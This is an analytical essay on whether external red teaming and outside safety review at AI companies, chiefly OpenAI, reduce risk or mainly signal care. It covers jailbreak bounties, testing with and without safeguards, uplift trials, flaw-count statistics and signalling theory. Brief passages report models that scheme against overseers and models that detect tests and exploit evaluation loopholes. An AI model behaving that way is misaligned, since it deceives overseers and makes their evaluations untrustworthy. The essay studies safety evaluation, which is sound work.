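# External red teaming and outside safety review at AI companies: risk reduction or reputational signal

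## What external red teaming and outside safety review are

In external red teaming, people outside an AI developer deliberately look for harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards in the developer's systems. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users or restricting access. Outside safety review is the umbrella term for red teaming and the other ways AI companies let outsiders examine their work, including structured tests of models by specialist organisations and audits of the company's own practices.

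The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a "red" team played the Soviet side so that planners could find out where their own plans would fail. Computer security borrowed the idea, using red teams to attack an organisation's systems the way a real intruder would. The term has a looser meaning in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defines it as structured probing of AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum's examples range from Anthropic's 150 hours of probing with biosecurity experts to a Google DeepMind language model that generated about 500,000 test questions for another model. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that people use the term for a broad range of methods, and that it was looking for clearer words, partly to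 avoid "false assurances". So when a company announces "external red teaming", readers can't tell from the phrase alone who did the testing, what they tested or how hard they tried.

### The forms of outside review

In an expert pool, the company keeps a list of specialists and calls on individuals as it needs them. The company picks the subject, and the specialist brings knowledge of, say, virology or election law.

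A contracted evaluator has its own tests and does third-party evaluation, which is structured testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by an organisation other than the developer. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task an AI agent can finish without help. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme, meaning they covertly work against the people overseeing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. It also describes a lighter variant, the methodology review, in which outsiders check the company's experiment instead of running one. OpenAI chose a methodology review for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big labs had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment.

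Government institutes run similar tests by agreement with the companies. The two mentioned most often are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company announced its agreement with the American institute in August 2024, and testers from both governments then evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models.

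A bug bounty pays people only if they find a flaw. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its GPT-5.5 model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal one works across many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the prize for the first single prompt that got answers to all five of a set of biology safety questions without triggering moderation. The company chose participants from a vetted list and from applications. A broader OpenAI bounty covers abuse of products that act on a user's behalf and pays up to $7,500, SecurityWeek reports. By contrast, OpenAI says it never makes payment to contracted evaluators depend on what they find.

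In an audit, an outsider checks a company's safety claims or practices against a stated standard. This differs from an evaluation, which tests what the model can do. The newest arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to some internal systems and staff.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. The following year it published an open call for a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network, so it would not have to assemble a new group before each major release. It listed 26 fields of interest, including obvious ones for AI safety (chemistry, biology, cybersecurity, alignment and child safety) but also anthropology, economics, linguistics, finance and steganography, which is hiding messages inside other messages.

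OpenAI's selection criteria were demonstrated expertise, a passion for AI safety, no conflicts of interest, fluency in more than one language, and diversity of background and geography. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI would choose whom to invite to each project and would favour new perspectives for each campaign, so a member might never work on a given model. It promised to pay members for their time on projects but did not publish a rate. Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI warned that some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their other research.

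The time commitment could be as small as 5 to 10 hours a year. That is enough for a toxicologist to check whether a model answers dangerous questions in her field correctly, but probably not enough to learn how a new model behaves and build an attack that takes days of trial and error. Actual hours may be similar. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, or roughly a dozen hours each on average, though a few may have worked for weeks.

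Applications to the Network closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said then that it "may re-open for future rounds", but the page still lists applications as closed and there is no sign of a second public call. In December 2024, OpenAI opened a separate programme for safety researchers who wanted to study its next models before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists the Network as part of the company's existing testing process.

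OpenAI's public documents have continued to mention the Network since then, though unevenly. In February 2025, the company told governments that it had an "extensive" Network. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on its video generator, credits "OpenAI's Red Team Network". A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards of a released model. The testers tried to produce forbidden content, probed uploads and attempted jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it tuned its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds in response. The company did not say how many people took part, for how long, or what they found.

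Elsewhere the wording is more general. The red-teaming section of the GPT-5 card refers to "groups of external red teamers", and the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 has separate headings for testing by UK AISI and "External Red-teaming Campaigns". The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". Members of the Network may well have done some of this work, but a reader can't tell from these phrases.

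Part of red teaming is now automated. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using external testers as well as more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces a model trained to attack other models, describes current approaches to red teaming as "not scalable".

### How a campaign runs

OpenAI has used external red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its fullest account of the method is the white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024). They use "campaign" to mean one effort with a defined scope, aimed at a particular model or kind of harm.

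A red teaming campaign starts with choosing testers based on the risks that worry the company. OpenAI's internal teams set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. They try to phrase each priority as a question about who could harm whom, and how. For GPT-4 they prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 they were more concerned about misleading pictures and bias. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the list. Next, the company decides which version of the model to give the testers.

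Red teaming exercises also vary in the interface testers use and the instructions they receive. Access through code lets testers run many prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would encounter. A purpose-built platform can show several answers side by side. OpenAI used one to have 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement compare GPT-5 with an older model on questions about planning violent attacks, without knowing which model gave which answer. Instructions can leave testers free to explore, which suits looking for unknown problems, or can specify the topic, the imagined attacker and the format of the findings.

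Testers use a set form to record the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a risk rating, and the reasons for the rating. In the last step, synthesis, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe or acceptable, and the procedure they describe leaves that decision to the company.

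Good examples then become automated tests that a company can easily rerun on every later model, so a few hours of human work can remain useful beyond one release. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations of the testers' prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the bad requests before any image appeared. Such tests will catch old problems if they return, but there is little reason to expect them to catch new ones.

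### What testers can learn before and after safeguards

The choice of model version decides what a campaign can find. Ahmad and colleagues separate four levels of access:

| Version the testers get | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | New capabilities as they first appear, in time to shape later training | The safety of the finished product; also some capability, because an early model is harder to use |
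| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals hold; capabilities that later training added | The safety of the finished product |
| Unreleased model with model and system safeguards | Whether filters and similar protections hold | Possibly the detection of misuse and action against offending users |
| Released product | How all the protections work together | Any warning before users get access |

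Testing a model without its safeguards helps show what could happen if they fail, and testing it with them helps show what a determined user can get today. Either result is easy to misread on its own. If testers get nothing harmful out of a guarded model, it may lack the dangerous knowledge, or it may have that knowledge behind a filter that someone will eventually get past. An alarming result from an early version may have little to do with the released product. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that if a guarded model refuses tasks in a capability test, its score will understate its real ability.

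Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, shows why a company might test both the raw model and the product built on it. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw model to map what could go wrong. Over 50 then attacked the product in weekly rounds with Microsoft's protections in place, and found risks beyond the list they started from, the Frontier Model Forum reports. Most of these testers were Microsoft's own staff.

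OpenAI gives some outsiders a similar range of model versions. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, it said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates. For work on biology and cybersecurity, it has also supplied versions with and without safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer any request, however harmful.

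### Purposes, limits and two hypotheses

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks, such as GPT-4o imitating a user's voice. The second is to find ways around existing safeguards. The third is to bring in knowledge the company lacks, for instance of medicine, law or regional politics. The fourth is to provide independent assessment, which they say strengthens trust in the results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

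*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) also lists six limitations. A campaign describes a model at one moment, and the company may change the model the week after. The work takes a lot of time and money. Thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can hurt the testers. A newly found jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks. Testers with research or business interests of their own gain an unfair head start from early access. And as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI's shorter public summary, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), keeps only the limitations about changing models, leaked jailbreaks and scarce expertise. The company under test also picks the testers, sets the scope and decides what to do about the findings. An outside critic would probably put this limitation first,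 but neither list includes it.

The white paper's conclusion does call for pairing red teaming with "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". Such a threshold is a level of risk, set in advance by someone other than the developer, at which the developer must act. Without one, a tester can report a serious flaw and the company can still release the model. OpenAI had thresholds when it updated governments in February 2025. It could deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. But OpenAI had written that rule itself, and an internal advisory group assessed the risk levels.

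Improving reputation is also a stated aim. The white paper's abstract lists "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits of red teaming, along with discovering new risks. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it aimed to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards by inviting outside experts. There is nothing improper in that, since good tests that the company acts on give people a sound reason to trust it more.

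One hypothesis is that these programmes reduce harm because outsiders find dangers the company would have missed, and the company then fixes them or holds the model back. The other is that they mainly improve the company's reputation. Outside review would then serve as a signal, an observable act from which people infer a quality they cannot see, in this case how careful the company is, while the released model stays much the same. Critics call it safety washing when a company presents an activity as evidence of safety even though it does little to reduce risk.

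Outside testing can both reduce risk and improve a company's reputation, even within a single campaign. OpenAI's Sora 2 system card reports that the company changed its filters after outside testing, and it also makes public that outsiders tested the product. A programme that improves a company's image may therefore still reduce risk. A list of fixed bugs, however, does not show how much risk the programme removed. Crediting the outsiders with a reduction requires knowing what the company would have found, fixed or delayed without them.

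## The baselines against which a risk reduction is measured

Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its staff have found 40 flaws in the safeguards, each a distinct way of getting the model to do something it should refuse. Outside testers find 30. The company fixes 20 of those 30 and announces that external red teaming has made the model safer.

That may well be true, but "safer" is a comparison, and the announcement doesn't state the baseline, the level of risk that the model would have to fall below. There are four obvious candidates.

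| Baseline | The question it suits | What the imaginary company would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | Does the model let anyone do harm they couldn't do before? | Whether the 30 flaws lead to anything that a search engine doesn't |
| Earlier or rival models | Is this release worse than what people can already use? | Whether last year's model, or a competitor's, gives the same answers |
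| The same model without safeguards | How much do the safeguards prevent? | How often the model gives harmful help with its protections off and on |
| The same company without outside testers | What did the outsiders change? | What the staff would have found and fixed on their own |

Only a comparison with the same company without outside testers measures how much the testing programme reduces risk. A weak model adds no risk to the world whether or not outsiders tested it, and a company with good engineers can build strong filters without help from an outside virologist. A system card can therefore report accurate figures for the other three comparisons without showing whether the outside testers made a difference.

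### What people could already do

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. This baseline is implicit in OpenAI's guidance for red teamers. In an appendix to their white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list questions for testers in each field. Under natural sciences, software, cybersecurity, weapons and AI research, testers are to ask where the model's capabilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape", which the appendix explains as changes in speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise a person needs. Testers can't judge these changes without knowing what people could do without the model. For example, a chemist who gets a correct answer about a toxin from the model also needs to know how long it would take someone to find the same answer in a library.

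Other questions in the appendix use different baselines or none. On privacy, testers ask whether the model can reveal private information, which needs no baseline. On tool use, they ask what browsing or running code adds to the model's own abilities. On persuasion, they ask whether the model is "more capable" of making persuasive arguments, but the appendix gives no baseline.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. It was written for open models, which can be downloaded, but most of it also applies to models that stay on a company's servers. For phishing emails, the analyst first names the threat and the attacker, because a lone fraudster and a state agency have different means. She then works out how much phishing already goes on, and what already stops it, such as spam filters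 and criminal law. Next, she looks for evidence of marginal risk. If filters catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model adds little risk. She then asks how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps using the same models. Finally, she states her assumptions and how unsure she is.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They found that none of the six was enough by itself to show added risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable for fake sexual images of others. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but the models let non-experts make them easily and of a chosen victim. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software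 vulnerabilities, where attackers and defenders had used such tools for years.

The second verdict, from February 2024, now looks outdated because it assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model had neared the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under the rules OpenAI published in 2025, a model crosses that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Marginal risk estimates should therefore state when they were made.

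Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet. This matters for red teaming because discovering new risks is the first purpose OpenAI gives for it. A tester who finds a new kind of harm has no existing baseline to compare it with, so someone has to work one out afterwards.

The imaginary company's risk reduction could be much smaller when measured by marginal risk. If 25 of the 30 flaws the outsiders found lead only to material anyone can find in a textbook, fixing them may spare the company embarrassment but hardly changes what a would-be poisoner can do. Fixing the other five could matter a great deal.

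### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift study is the usual way to measure marginal risk directly. Uplift is how much more successful people with the model are at a task than a control group without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience came to a fully equipped lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. Their only lab training was in safety. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The three core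 tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to models multiplying them by more than two and a half.

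Four beginners in the trial made a virus in eight weeks with the help of chatbots. Without a control group, a headline reporting this would have been frightening and accurate. But five people in the control group also made one using search engines and videos, which removes most of the reason to blame the chatbots. Beginners' ability to make a virus is still a reason to worry.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary of this null result, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6 times. But the team planned the trial around expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. That is slightly more than a doubling, and a doubling lies well inside the interval. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting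 a doubling of the odds.

Several other measurements favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered outcome. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none, at least for separate tasks.

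The result also reflects the models available in mid-2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. Joe Torres, a senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often quickly give plausible but wrong answers. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a later analysis of the participants' chats, by the non-profit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back. That makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because better models give fewer wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

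They also disclosed that their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a representative on the advisory board. They say the funders had no authority over the design.

With a different control group, the trial would have measured something else. If the controls had used a chatbot from 2024, it would have measured what newer models add to older ones. If they had used the same models with safety classifiers switched on, it would have measured the effect of the classifiers. The models in the trial ran without classifiers, so it provides no evidence on how much classifiers would have helped. The researchers also blocked the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. This kept the comparison clean, but internet search without such summaries is now rare.

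Studies of on-screen tasks have found much more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale Labs, the research division of the American firm Scale AI, with SecureBio and university researchers, compared novices using models with novices using only the internet. It included 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written tasks, and 47 with a technical background for coding tasks. Novices with models consistently did better. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 28%, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

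The novices' 28% is impressive compared with the experts' result but rather poor compared with that of the unaided models, which suggests that the novices wasted much of the help they had. Neither comparison shows what the same novices would do at a lab bench. According to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial, access to o3 and competing models made no significant difference to whether beginners finished the core tasks.

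Companies have to decide whether to release a model before such evidence is complete. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A trial with nine successes in total can fail to find uplift, but it cannot rule uplift out.

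### Baselines that rivals set

Comparing a model with its predecessors or competitors costs less than running an eight-week laboratory study, and the result is relevant to deciding whether to release the model. If a rival's model already provides some kind of dangerous help, a second model that provides the same help may add little risk. However, this baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

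Suppose the level of risk in the world is 100, and each of five companies allows itself to raise the level it finds by up to 10%. If each adds the full 10%, the risk is 110 after the first release, 121 after the second, and 161 after the fifth. All five companies can truthfully report a small marginal risk. If they had instead agreed to keep the total at or below 110, the second release would have needed stronger safeguards.

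OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when it appeared.

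The conditions prevent OpenAI from using the clause to make its safeguards weaker than those of the least careful developer, so two companies following it could not keep lowering each other's safeguards without limit. But that limit falls whenever a more reckless developer comes along. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because the reckless release has already raised the level from which OpenAI would measure an increase. Two companies could even use each other's releases as an excuse, since each could correctly say that withholding its own model would achieve little while the other's was available, though withholding both would achieve a lot.

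Rivals' models affect OpenAI's risk assessment even if the company never invokes the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group should consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. But the framework defines a dangerous capability against a baseline that competitors' later releases can't change. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

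A fixed baseline such as 2021 also has a drawback: it overstates what a single model adds, because in 2026 someone who can't use OpenAI's newest model will use another one. It does capture what the industry as a whole has added, which is lost when every company measures from last month. If a company reported its results against both baselines, readers could see how far the recent one has moved.

It is unclear how long OpenAI's clause will keep this form. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but according to Constantin, the company was rewriting it by August.

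If the imaginary company's previous model had 120 flaws and its new one has 100, the company might report a one-sixth reduction in flaws. It may have trained the new model better, or the previous model's outside testers may have supplied the examples for that training, in which case they deserve some of the credit. Comparing the two models' flaw counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

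### The same model without its safeguards

A company can measure what its safeguards achieve by running the same requests through the model with them off and then on. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests without safeguards and on none with them. The safeguards then account for 900 of the 1,000 safe outcomes on those requests.

If the model tested without safeguards performs worse than it could, the test will understate how much risk the safeguards have to contain. Even when OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

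The estimate also depends on which protections the company switches off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company overview from November 2026, describes several layers of protection. Switching off only the layer that blocks harmful requests gives a different estimate from switching off every layer. Real users may provide a check on both estimates. Scale Labs reports that refusals by the models did not appear to make a meaningful difference in the on-screen biology study.

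None of this is yet evidence about outside testers. The people who designed the safeguards deserve the credit for the difference between 900 and zero. Outside testers share that credit only to the extent that their findings made the safeguards better than they would otherwise have been.

### The same company without outside testers

Measuring how much an outside review reduced risk requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical case, a company's records show that its staff had already found 12 of the 30 flaws the outside reviewers reported, but not the other 18.

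Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of all the fish they marked. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works for flaws in the same way. The outsiders found 12 of the staff's 40 flaws, or 30%. If the two groups searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the outsiders should have found about 30% of all the flaws there are. They found 30, so the total is about 100:

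total ≈ (found by staff × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Staff found 40 flaws and outsiders found 30, including 12 that both found, for a total of 58 different flaws. Outsiders alone found 18 of these. An estimated 100 flaws exist, which leaves 42 that nobody found. That estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12, and chance alone would allow anything from about 65 to 130.

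After a flaw is found, the company still has to fix it, and the fix can fail when an attacker rewords the request or the company updates the model. If the company fixes two thirds of the flaws it knows about and three quarters of those fixes last, half of all known flaws go away for good.

| | Flaws found | Fixed for good | Flaws remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 40 | 20 | 80 |
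| Staff and outsiders | 58 | 29 | 71 |

The external testers' work reduces the number of remaining flaws by 11%, from 80 to 71. The company could make this look larger with other true figures. It could say that red teaming of all kinds removed 29% of the flaws, but that includes what the staff would have done anyway. It could also say that 15 of the external testers' 30 findings led to lasting fixes, but six of those fixes were for flaws already on the staff's list, so the external testers accounted for only nine additional fixes.

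Even the figure of nine depends on what "without outsiders" means. The company could have spent the money for outside testing on more staff time. If the extra time had turned up 10 of the 18 flaws that only outsiders found, the staff would have found 50 flaws and removed 25, leaving 75. The advantage of using outsiders would then be four flaws instead of nine. Staff who know that outsiders are coming may also search harder beforehand. In that case, some of the 40 flaws on the staff's list were found because of the programme, and nine is too low. Or staff may search less carefully because they expect the outsiders to catch whatever they miss, in which case nine is too high.

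The overlap can also be measured only if the two groups search separately and record their findings before comparing them. If the outsiders report a flaw and the staff then stop looking for it, nobody will know whether the staff would have found it later.

### How correlated search biases the estimate

The figure of 100 assumes that the two groups find flaws independently, which is generous. Testers tend to know the same tricks and read the same papers, and some flaws are easier to find than others, so both groups will find the easy ones. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. In an extreme case, the model has another 100 flaws that neither group could find, perhaps because finding them takes a month of work or a language that no tester speaks. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the formula would still give 100, but the real total would be 200. That would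 leave 180 flaws without outsiders and 171 with them, a fall of 5% instead of 11%.

The opposite error happens if the company sends outsiders where its staff have not looked, because the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too high. With six shared flaws instead of 12, the formula gives 200. A company has good reason to divide the work this way, since it hires outsiders partly for knowledge it lacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe how internal teams at OpenAI also guide the outsiders. That is sensible for finding flaws, but it violates the independence that the estimate needs. The overlap could rise or fall, depending on whether the guidance points testers towards the staff's discoveries or away from them.

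The bias matters less to a programme's value than it might seem, because the nine additional flaws that the company removes are recorded whatever the total. The bias does distort estimates of what share of all flaws those nine represent and how many remain.

### Why 11% fewer flaws need not mean 11% less harm

A count of fixed flaws gives each one equal weight, even though flaws differ in how much harm they allow and how easy they are to exploit. One might let a user produce a rude poem, while another might help someone poison a reservoir. Exploiting a flaw can take an expert a week, or it can take only a short message that strangers can copy. If one of nine fixed flaws could be exploited with a simple prompt that was about to spread through a criminal forum, fixing that flaw could prevent half of all the harm, whereas fixing nine obscure flaws may prevent almost none.

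Attackers can also look for other flaws when one has been fixed. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of discovering any given flaw, independently of the others. He finds at least one flaw 55% of the time if the model has 80, and 51% of the time if it has 71. That is a relative drop of about 8%, compared with an 11% drop in the number of flaws. The outsiders' work makes almost no difference against a more persistent attacker with a 5% chance per flaw, who succeeds 98% of the time against 80 flaws and 97% of the time against 71.

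On the other hand, testers probably find the easier flaws, which attackers find too. Removing nine flaws that attackers would have found next month does more good than removing nine chosen at random. Which effect is larger depends on how closely the testers' searches resemble the attackers'. A company can get some evidence of this by checking whether testers had already found the flaws that turn up in real misuse.

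### Rare failures and tests that are not random

Comparing how often the model fails before and after outside testing, instead of tracking individual flaws, works for common failures. Measuring rare failures this way soon requires an unmanageable number of tests.

The guarded model in the example failed on none of 1,000 requests, but its true failure rate may not be zero, even if those requests were a random sample of the ones that matter. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). So by the usual 95% standard, a rate of up to 0.3% remains possible, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* random trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

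Showing that a programme has reduced an already low failure rate takes many trials. If a programme halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher who runs 1,000 trials of each version would expect about 10 failures before and five after, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 4,700 trials per group, which would produce about 47 failures before and 24 after. If the rates are ten times lower, she needs about 47,000 per group. A computer can send 94,000 prompts in an afternoon, but a study of beginners in a biology lab can't recruit that many people. Counts of real incidents would need similarly large samples, and researchers have far less control over who does the counting.

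These formulas also assume that the trials are a random sample, which red-team attempts are not. A tester picks requests that she thinks will break the model, learns from each refusal and tries a better one. If she succeeds on 50 out of 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary requests cause harm. If she never succeeds, the rule of three doesn't apply to the next attacker, who may have an idea that she didn't. Once anyone has a jailbreak that works reliably, the success rate of attacks jumps from nearly zero to nearly one, because other people can copy it.

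If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will also be unrepresentative of real use, even if the prompts are a perfectly random sample. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A random sample of a company's real traffic gives a decent estimate of how often ordinary users encounter failures. But it contains hardly any determined attackers, who are the focus of the most serious tests. Resistance to these attackers is better measured by the hours of skilled work needed to break the safeguards than by the failure rate per request. Experiments on jailbreak resistance can measure those hours, and repeating them after outside testing can show whether the number has gone up.

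## When outside review informs and when it only signals

A company can count the flaws that outside testers found, or the hours they needed to break its safeguards, but its customers, investors and regulators usually can't. They have to judge how careful the company is from the fact that it hired outsiders, and perhaps from a summary of the results. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, in settings such as hiring and the sale of goods.

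### The separation condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Workers in one group produce 1 unit of value, and workers in the other produce 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *r* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get *r* units if 2 − *r*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the applicants perfectly.

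Education in this example makes nobody more productive. The employer can use it to identify the better workers only because it costs them less. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree.

The same condition applies to outside review. Suppose that having a review is worth 10 to an AI company, in sales, investment and goodwill from regulators. It costs a careful company 2, mostly in fees and staff time. It costs a careless one 12, because the reviewers will find embarrassing problems that take months to fix. The careful company gains 8 from a review and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful company buys one. In general, a review separates the two if

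cost to the careful company < benefit < cost to the careless company

Now suppose each company can choose what the reviewers examine and which findings to publish. The careless company has them examine its strongest product, keeps the worst findings private and skips most of the repairs. Its cost falls to 3, so it gains 7, and both companies buy reviews. Outsiders who hear that a company has bought one learn nothing about how careful it is.

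A high price doesn't help tell two companies apart if both pay it. If the fee rose by 5, the reviews would cost them 7 and 8, and both would still buy. A bigger reward can make a review less informative. If governments reserved large contracts for companies with outside reviews, the benefit might rise from 10 to 15, and the careless company would then buy even the demanding review that costs it 12. Once every company has a review, none can easily stop, because people would wonder what it was hiding.

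AI companies differ from Spence's job applicants in two important ways. In his model, employers learn how good each worker is after hiring, so they can correct mistaken beliefs about a signal. AI companies' customers learn about common failures quickly, because users post jailbreaks soon after a release. They learn more slowly about protection against rare disasters, because a company with poor protection may go years without one. On the other hand, Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies release models every few months, so a company that misrepresents one review casts doubt on its next system card.

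Spence also noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A jailbreak test might show which companies have good filters without showing which ones protect their model weights from theft.

### What a clean report is worth

Passing a review is better evidence than merely buying one, but how much better depends on how many unsafe models the reviewers catch. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe and safe models always pass. Reviewers who catch 90% of the unsafe models let two through, along with the 80 safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe is then 2 in 82, or about 2%. Reviewers who catch only 30% let 14 through, and the chance is 14 in 94, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where *d* is the share of unsafe models that the reviewers catch:

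P(unsafe, given a clean report) = 0.2 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

In both cases, a company could truthfully announce that independent experts had found no serious problems. The announcement would remove most of a reader's worry in the first case, but only about a quarter in the second. Companies could estimate *d* by planting known flaws in a test model and counting how many the reviewers find, though reviewers may be better at finding planted flaws than natural ones.

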